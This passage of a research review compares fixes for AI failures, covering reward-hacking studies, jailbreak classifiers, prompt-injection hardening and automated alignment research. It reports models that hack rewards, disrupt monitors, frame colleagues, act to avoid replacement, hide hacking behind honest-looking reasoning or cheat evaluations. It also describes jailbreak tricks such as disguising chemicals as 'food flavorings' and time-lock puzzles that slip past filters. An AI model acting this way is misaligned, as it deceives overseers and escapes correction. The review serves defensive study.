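Part of that gap existed before reinforcement learning began. The documents alone raised the Monitor Disruption score from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to the average of the ten numbers. The document-trained model must therefore have started with an overall score of roughly 0.36, as high as the worst ordinary hacker's final score. Jose and Stastny don't know why the Monitor Disruption score rose so much. Diluting the documents to 1% of the mixture did not help.

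They repeated the analysis without Monitor Disruption:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Document-trained Llama | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On this measure, learning to hack did about four times as much damage to the document-trained model. Training it in the patched environment raised its score only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the hacking rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The difference between the two groups of hackers remained significant (p = 2/126 ≈ 0.016).

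The table also weakens the case for inoculation. Without Monitor Disruption, hacking raised the original model's score by only 0.033, so an inoculation prompt had very little increase to prevent. Inoculated models still scored lower than hacking models that weren't inoculated, but only modestly.

The evidence about the documents also calls for caution because the four runs appear to have started from a single document-trained model, so the p-value can't account for chance differences in what a model learns from the documents. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026), an informal report on a few days' work with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, suggests that these differences can be large. Training on the same documents about reward hacks with two different random seeds gave misalignment scores of 0.062 and 0.142 before any reinforcement learning.

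### Why the documents may have backfired

Jose and Stastny suggest that Llama already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents strengthened this association while teaching the model to say the opposite. To test whether documents could ever influence how learning to hack changes a model, they wrote about 19,000 more, describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor the hacking alone had much effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they admit they can't tell from the experiment which difference between the two cases mattered.

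The documents may also have been a poor match for what Llama did in training. The magazine article praises AI systems that find loopholes "and tell us about them", and one of the multiple-choice questions describes a system that sends its developers a report. Llama ended the program early and collected the reward without reporting the loophole, so it could have believed the article and still concluded that it was behaving badly. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the model also approved of the hacks themselves.

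A general message may not be enough. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), Jose found that complex traits needed a very detailed inoculation prompt. The only prompt that eventually worked was based heavily on the one used to generate the training data. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the two specific hacks in their environment might have worked better.

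### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three possible hacks. The models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters. Some learned about the hacks from a prompt that asked them not to use any. Others learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, which were not meant as a fix.

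Reward hacking was easy to produce, but wider misbehaviour was patchy. The table gives results for some of the more misaligned models.

| Model | Source of the hacks | Average misalignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
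| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages match the sum of the four published test results divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped still count as zero. Dividing by four would raise every average by half, but most would still be low. One test accounts for much of the misbehaviour in the Olmo models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo also became slightly more misaligned when it trained on the same problems with the hacks disabled, so hacking did not cause all of its score.

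Jose and Stastny accurately describe this study as finding no measurable benefit from inoculation, but the evidence is only six training runs of the smallest Olmo model, each with a different prompt. The prompts ranged from requests to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The highest rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague came from models trained with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. A reader asked in the comments how much to conclude from this, given the low rates and wide error bars, and one of the researchers agreed that it was hard to say much.

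The two document-trained runs of Olmo 7B in the table differed only in their random seed, yet their Frame Colleague rates were 26 percentage points apart. So with one run per prompt, a helpful prompt could easily look harmful.

### Why the replications might differ

Model size may explain the difference, since Jose and Stastny's model was ten times as large as the one in the inoculation experiment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of Jose and Stastny's model, showed it in one of two runs. But size can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-OSS-120B is larger than Llama and showed hardly any increase in misalignment when it learned about the hacks from its prompt. The effects of training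 on insecure code may also spread differently from those of reward hacking.

Another possibility is that the smaller models had not learned to associate reward hacking with wrongdoing. Golechha and colleagues suggest that misbehaviour spreads when a model infers from its bad actions that it is a bad model. A model without that association, or with only a weak self-concept, would have no basis for this inference, so there would be no spread of misbehaviour for inoculation to prevent.

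The training settings also differed, as the inoculation runs on Olmo used a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. In other experiments, the researchers found that models trained with a higher penalty often hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models also misbehaved less elsewhere, perhaps because they had memorised the hack without reasoning about it. The studies also measured somewhat different things. Golechha and colleagues used a strict judge that counted only clear signs of ill intent or deliberate harm, while Petri's eight scores also cover milder faults, such as doing something disappointing.

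The coding problems themselves are a less likely explanation. The Qwen experiment also used 103 problems with wrong tests. Its document-trained models learned to hack, but the experiment found little wider misbehaviour. However, it had only two runs per group, and its models mostly learned a single crude hack.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by measuring how strongly several models disapprove of reward hacking, then training each model in the same environment with and without an inoculation prompt. If disapproval matters, inoculation should help most in the models that disapproved most.

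### Does each link have its own fix?

In Llama, patching stopped the hacking and kept wider misbehaviour low. Inoculation kept wider misbehaviour low but did not stop the hacking. Patching did better on the first link and about as well on the second, so this is not a crossover. A developer who can find and close the loophole doesn't need to decide whether the later misbehaviour is inner or outer.

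Inoculation is useful when nobody knows where the loophole is. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. But the inoculation prompt is ordinary English, so a user can type something similar and bring the bad behaviour back. Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a new token that developers remove before release. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a version of ordinary inoculation, and 0.1% of the time after their method. They believe their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

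The inoculation prompt and the documents were both generalisation-side fixes for the second link, and they carried a similar message, yet the prompt helped and the documents made things worse. Someone who knew only that the second link was an inner failure would have had no reason to prefer either fix. The most obvious difference between them was the stage of training at which the model received the message.

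*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* comes close to combining the two. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained it to give risky advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents. Misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Documents can therefore help when later training refers back to them, although ordinary inoculation did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. The separation was also imperfect, since telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token that marks the mode, raised its rate of risky advice to 51%.

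Documents can also help when the later training is consistent with them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents explaining how an AI should behave and why, then on conversations showing that behaviour. In tests where a model could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced, the two stages together cut the rate of such actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, by contrast, the later training was bringing out an association that the documents had to counteract.

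Without such support, the effect of the documents may fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that behave well. This improved its answers to similar multiple-choice questions, but after reasoning training it did no better overall in realistic tasks than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Fading can't explain the Llama result, though, because it should have left the model scoring about the same as a reward-hacking model that never saw the documents, not worse.

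Fixes applied afterwards can leave misbehaviour that standard tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* reports experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment, but they misbehaved again when a prompt asked them to format their answers like code. Patching a reward after a model has learned to hack it might leave similar hidden misbehaviour, but Jose and Stastny tested the patch only from the start of training.

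Another option is to stop training early, which is normally a remedy for proxy gaming. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping in time prevented it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill being trained. Early stopping may work less well for reward hacking, because in Llama wider misbehaviour rose together with the hacking.

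These results suggest that the stage at which developers intervene can matter more than the name of the failure, but they don't show that later is better. Khalifa and colleagues found that removing hacked examples before reinforcement learning preserved performance on the real task better than inoculation prompting during training, although penalties during training preserved it too. The interventions also differed in more than their stage. An inoculation prompt is short, specific and present in every training episode, while the documents were long, general and absent once the hacking began. A cleaner experiment would give one model a message in documents, a second model the same message in training prompts, and a third model both.

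## Robustness and monitoring failures: hardening the system or detecting the fault

If the names "robustness failure" and "monitoring failure" are a good guide to the fix, testing both fixes on both kinds of failure should show that hardening works better on robustness failures and detection works better on monitoring failures. But the two failures often occur together, as when a car brakes for a stop sign on a shirt, so developers can try either fix on the same case.

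### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered input and classifying it correctly are closer in difficulty than they look. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph to fool a system that labels images. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with the photograph, while a hardened system has to label it correctly.

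In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and never gives a wrong label to an altered version within ε of x, though it may reject that version. Distance could mean, for example, the largest change to any one pixel. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that labels everything and is robust up to ε/2. Given an image z, the classifier takes two steps:

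1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker made z by changing x by at most ε/2. There is always something for the search to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, z′, but z′ must also be close to x:

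d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label for z′ is correct. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 becomes a detector robust to ε if it rejects every image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, although it will then reject some unaltered images too.

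The search makes the new classifier far too slow to use. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures, has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² images to check, or about 10²⁹³¹. Faster searches exist, but nobody knows one that always succeeds when the detector is a neural network.

The theorem shows that a company with a good detector could also have a good classifier without extra training data, but not that the classifier would need a similar amount of computing power. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If he is right, a claim to detect attacks of size ε should be about as surprising as a claim to correctly classify attacks of size ε/2.

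By this standard, the results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked were implausibly good. One detector's designers reported 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, while the best known classifier reached only 30% at half that size. Most of the designers had tested their detectors against a fixed set of attacks rather than attacks built to beat them, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Detection and classification matched well where accuracy was mathematically guaranteed. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes of a certain size, and a classifier had 39% at half that size.

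### What the theorem leaves out

Attacks on language models often don't fit the theorem, because it assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change the input. Someone who rewrites a forbidden request as a riddle may change every word. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study attackers who can submit any input but have limited computing power, and note that Tramèr's argument doesn't apply to such attackers.

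They also prove that hardening can happen after training. In their artificial task, each valid answer takes some further steps of computation and can serve as the next, harder question. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until a question needs more steps than the model's training provided for. Encryption hides how hard each question is, so the model can't flag the hard ones. A defender who does extra computation after seeing a question can still answer the hard ones. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a language model safer.

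Detection has limits when the detector is separate from the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches a more powerful model. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long series of calculations to solve. The model has time to solve it and follow the instruction. If such puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

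They conclude that outside filters alone can't ensure safety. The proof shows only that some contrived models defeat every such filter, so a filter might still work well on the models people use. A detector that reads the model's own activations might also avoid the problem, because it could look for the instruction after the model had solved the puzzle.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of which lead to harmful answers. A detector catches 99% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Now suppose the developers harden the model and halve the number of harmful answers:

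| | Harmful answers | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100 | 99 | About 10,000 | 0.98% | 1 |
| Detector and hardening | 50 | 49.5 | About 10,000 | 0.49% | 0.5 |

After hardening, about one alarm in 200 is real, down from about one in 100. The detector is as accurate as before and less harm gets through, but anyone who judged the detector by its share of real alarms would think hardening had damaged it. Hardening does make the reviewers' job more tedious, because they must read twice as many alarms to find a real one.

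The better fix depends on what happens after an alarm. Hardening alone stops 50 harmful answers. If every alarm automatically blocks the answer, the detector alone stops 99 harmful answers but also blocks 10,000 harmless ones. If people have to review the alarms and have time for only 1,000, chosen at random, they will find about 10 of the harmful answers. Hardening is then the better single fix against the same attacks.

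The rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some faults. In a document discussing its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one kind of fault found by monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than 100 in a million.

### Classifiers that block harmful answers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of detectors that block answers automatically. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples. They then trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers as they were generated. The classifiers were designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject such as chemical weapons.

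The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They then compared its parts on a sample of the attackers' prompts:

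| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

This contradicts the simple prediction that hostile inputs like these attacks call for hardening, because detection helped much more than safety training did. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The attacks rarely succeeded even with no protection, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers. The safety training was also the model's general training to avoid harm, and training aimed at these particular attacks might have done better.

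A later version of Anthropic's classifiers was more practical. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic has since said that people it paid to attack the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

Attackers also exploited the separation between the two classifiers. They could scatter a forbidden question through computer code for the model to reassemble, or have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Either the prompt or the answer might look harmless to a classifier that didn't see both. These disguises could also make the model less useful to the attacker, since two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

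Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. To reduce compute, they added a less demanding classifier that screens every conversation and passes on only suspicious ones. In the final system, a probe does the screening, using a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced.

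| System | Computing cost relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly saves computing, but the evidence that it protects better is weaker. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The attackers' rewards and target questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

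Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, because the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% after Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and tuned it for their comparison.

Using two stages also reduces false alarms. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, or about 55,000 of every million requests, while the whole system flagged only 500 per million. If 99 of those 500 were real, as in the invented example, about one alarm in five would be real instead of one in a hundred. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because the second classifier checks them before the system refuses anything.

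### Training the model to resist

Other developers have supplemented general safety training by training models on the attacks themselves, mostly prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one such effort. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired each with a response that ignored the hidden instruction, and added these examples to Gemini 2.5's training data. They then tested the model on fixed attacks written for Gemini 2.0 and on adaptive attacks, which an automated method kept revising against the model itself. The goal of the adaptive attacks was to steal a user's passport number through an email tool, which had appeared in the training examples, or a calendar tool, which hadn't.

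In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the more trusted instruction when two conflict, for example when a user tries to override the developer. Another model wrote the attacks and revised them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, so they became harder as it improved. A short program scored each response. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

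| Model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Fixed | 92% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Adaptive, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Adaptive, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | Adaptive, by people | 36.2% | 11.8% |

The first row would be very misleading by itself. The figures for adaptive attacks on Gemini are for the strongest of three methods. Against another method, which adds random-looking text, training cut the success rate from 74.8% to 4.2% for email and from 98.6% to zero for the calendar. Hardening could look like a near-complete fix or almost no fix, depending on the attack. The before-and-after comparison for Gemini also reflects every other difference between the two versions.

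GPT-5-Mini's results can't be compared directly with Gemini's, because the attacks and the definitions of success differed. But its hardening remained effective against people who adapted their attacks. It also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% in tests where the system prompt contained a safety policy. The side effects were small. Scores on science and maths questions hardly changed, while the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%.

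A simple change to the prompt protected Gemini more than the training did. When the researchers followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, the strongest calendar attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time. With both the warning and the training, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. The warning and the training both harden the model, so the developers couldn't have chosen between them just by classifying the problem as a robustness failure. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

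Detectors vary just as much. Google DeepMind tried a simple one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and tuned it to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless text. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though nobody had adapted it to evade the detector. Many of the attacks were in ordinary English, so they contained no improbable text to flag.

Recent figures for Anthropic's models suggest that adding safeguards can still prevent more attacks than a new generation of model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, browser attacks without extra safeguards succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. But only 5.9% succeeded against Mythos Preview without safeguards, and The Decoder reports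 that no attack on the newer Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. A true success rate of about 2% could also produce that result.

A low success rate per attempt may not be enough if attackers can keep trying. VentureBeat also reports tests in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. A developer could use detection to limit attempts, for example by suspending an account after several alarms.

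Hardening and detection can also reinforce each other. The Gemini researchers expect hardening to push attackers towards more resource-intensive methods that may be easier to detect. But training a model against its own monitor can make misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Is a blocking classifier a monitoring fix?

Anthropic's classifiers seem like a monitoring fix because they detect harmful text. They are also a robustness fix if "the system" means the model together with its classifiers, because the same hostile prompt no longer produces a harmful answer for the user. Tramèr's definition allows this too, since it counts a detector that rejects an attack as robust.

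The same classifier can be a monitor or a defence, depending on how it is used. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting the answers users received, so they acted only as monitors. Connecting them to a switch that stops the answer would make them a defence.

In the first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how they had set up the system. Users could receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. A better detector would not have helped, and a more robust model would not have been needed if the system had stopped the answer on time.

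Users may see little difference between the two kinds of protection. Reco, a security company, gave Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores in its own tests. Fable 5 returned nothing in 61% of cases, while Opus 4.8 did so in 1% and usually explained its refusals. The difference matters more to a developer deciding what to repair, because a blocked answer doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted.

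Anthropic lists classifiers separately from safety training and from offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. It says it gives the classifiers a "safety margin", so that they block some harmless requests close to the forbidden ones, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A margin makes sense for a classifier that has to decide before the user sees the answer, whereas an offline reviewer can take longer and look at more evidence.

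It seems most useful to call a classifier a robustness fix if it stops the harm automatically, and a monitoring fix if it only alerts someone to it. This classifies a fix by its effect on the user instead of by its technology. By this definition, most of the evidence above compares two ways of making a system robust, and we can learn little from it about faults that nobody has noticed.

### Faults that need one fix more than the other

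Slow drift is a clearer case for monitoring. The error rate of a model that sorts patients' letters by urgency might rise steadily from 2% to 4% over 20 weeks as treatments and wording change. No single letter is hostile or even unusual, so there is no attack to train against, and a detector that examines letters one at a time would find nothing.

Someone has to check a sample of the model's decisions. With 1,000 checked letters a week, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 2% by about 0.4 points, so a rise to 4% stands out. With only 100 letters, it moves the rate by about 1.4 points, and the same rise could be due to chance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes coping with changed circumstances as robustness, which suggests hardening the system, and retraining on recent letters may well be the eventual repair. The hospital could retrain every month without looking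 for drift, but it would still need people to label recent letters correctly, which is most of the work of monitoring.

Detection is much less useful when there is nothing safe to do after an alarm. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a car travelling at speed still has to steer after an alarm about its perception system. If the driver has no time to take over, the perception system has to identify the road correctly.

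It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year, each costing €1,000. Hardening prevents half of them. Monitoring finds 95% within a day, but only after the damage. If the agent deleted files, staff can restore them from a backup for €10 each. If it sent customers' passport numbers to a stranger, nobody can take them back. With these invented figures, the yearly costs are:

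| Mistake | No fix | Hardening | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files, with a backup | €100,000 | €50,000 | €5,950 |
| Leaked passport numbers | €100,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |

This is a crossover, but it can't be predicted from the names of the failures. The same hidden instruction in an email could cause either mistake, and the company could fail to notice either one. The rows differ in whether detection comes early enough to prevent or repair the damage. A classifier that blocked 95% of the leaks would reduce the cost in the second row to €5,000, not counting the cost of the classifier or of the legitimate messages it stopped.

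Detecting a leak late can still prevent the next one by showing which defence failed. Detection can also help check a claim that a defence has failed. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and then reviewed recent usage. It found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Hardening the model further would not have shown whether anyone had done so.

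## Trying fixes across many named failures

A company that trains a general-purpose model may have to deal with flattery, jailbreaks, deception and several other failures in the same model. Comparing fixes for one pair of failures at a time would be slow. A few recent studies have tested many fixes, or addressed many failures, at once.

### How AI agents searched for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for fixes to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. They trained the model with each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.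 The agents could not use answers written by a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

Share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks. That mean counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

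The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded 39 for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, these methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but a drop of about 10 points could pass this check.

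For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it.

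### Why the agents settled on different methods

For each failure, the agents mostly converged on one kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on non-flattering answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This pattern doesn't by itself show that each failure needs its own fix.

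Chen and colleagues instead attribute the convergence to the existing literature. Before each search, four other agents surveyed published work, and one looked specifically for methods already used on that failure. The searching agents could then see one another's scores and extend one another's code. They could therefore converge on a popular method even if others would have worked equally well.

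The agents did respond to results. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched about halfway through from imitating good answers to preference optimisation, because it scored better. But preference optimisation was also the usual method for power seeking, so in these cases responding to results made the fixes for different failures more alike.

In another experiment, the agents could only train methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks for both sycophancy and power seeking. In Petri, the automated audit used earlier on Llama, the surprising method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Power seeking, at least, didn't seem to need the standard recipe, although a surprising method could still include preference optimisation.

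The choice of method mattered for sycophancy. Agents that could only train a model to imitate example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether a different method would work better for another failure.

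### The missing table

To find out whether differently named failures need different fixes, somebody would have to try the best method for each failure on the other nine. Chen and colleagues didn't do this. The results would show whether each failure responds best to its own method or one method works best for almost all of them. The failures might also form groups, with one method working best for jailbreaks and prompt injection, say, and another for deception and hallucination.

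Researchers could fill in such a table in two ways. They could take a model already trained against sycophancy and measure its power seeking, which would show whether the training reduces that too. Or they could use the same training method with new data about power seeking, which would show whether the method works only for sycophancy. A developer choosing a fix for power seeking needs to know how well the adapted method works.

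Either way, the other methods would need as much tuning as each failure's own method, which the agents picked from about 150 attempts. The comparison would also have to use one model for all the failures. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model with plenty of room to improve, so they studied sycophancy in a Qwen model and power seeking in a Llama model. But they used one model, Qwen3.5-2B, for sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking. Filling in a table for those three failures, with three runs in each cell, would take about 14 hours of training on one processor, plus time for tuning and evaluation.

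A method can also transfer badly between tests of the same failure. One method that agents tuned on a prompt injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. A poor result on a different failure would mean little if the method did just as badly on a new test of the failure it was tuned on. One name may also cover several mechanisms. Chen and colleagues point out that lying under pressure differs from following an instruction to lie, and that a fix for one need not help with the other.

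### Consistency training on two failures

The best human idea and the best AI method for deception were both forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt as it would if something irrelevant were removed. The two proposals cited some of the same earlier papers, so their agreement is not independent evidence that deception needs this fix.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried the method on both failures. In sycophancy, a model may answer a factual question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In a jailbreak, it may refuse a harmful request until somebody wraps it in a story. For each failure, the researchers paired a clean prompt with a wrapped one that added text such as the suggestion or the story. In answer matching, which they call bias-augmented consistency training, the model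 learns to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. In activation matching, it learns to produce similar internal activations over the shared end of both prompts.

They also tried preference optimisation, treating the answer to the clean prompt as better than the answer to the wrapped prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the user's wrong answer and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

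| Model | Failure | No fix | Preference optimisation | Activation matching | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Sycophancy | 51.1% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| | Jailbreaks | 54.4% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sycophancy | 29.6% | 28.1% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| | Jailbreaks | 71.3% | 1.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sycophancy | 37.9% | 33.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| | Jailbreaks | 88.8% | 20.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
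| Gemma 3 27B | Sycophancy | 32.2% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| | Jailbreaks | 76.4% | 5.6% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sycophancy | 14.0% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| | Jailbreaks | 67.8% | 3.5% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

In every model except the smallest, activation matching did better than preference optimisation on sycophancy and worse on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues don't remark on this crossover, which they measured on the same models with the same fixes. Their confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs, so the repetition across four models is better evidence for the crossover than the intervals are.

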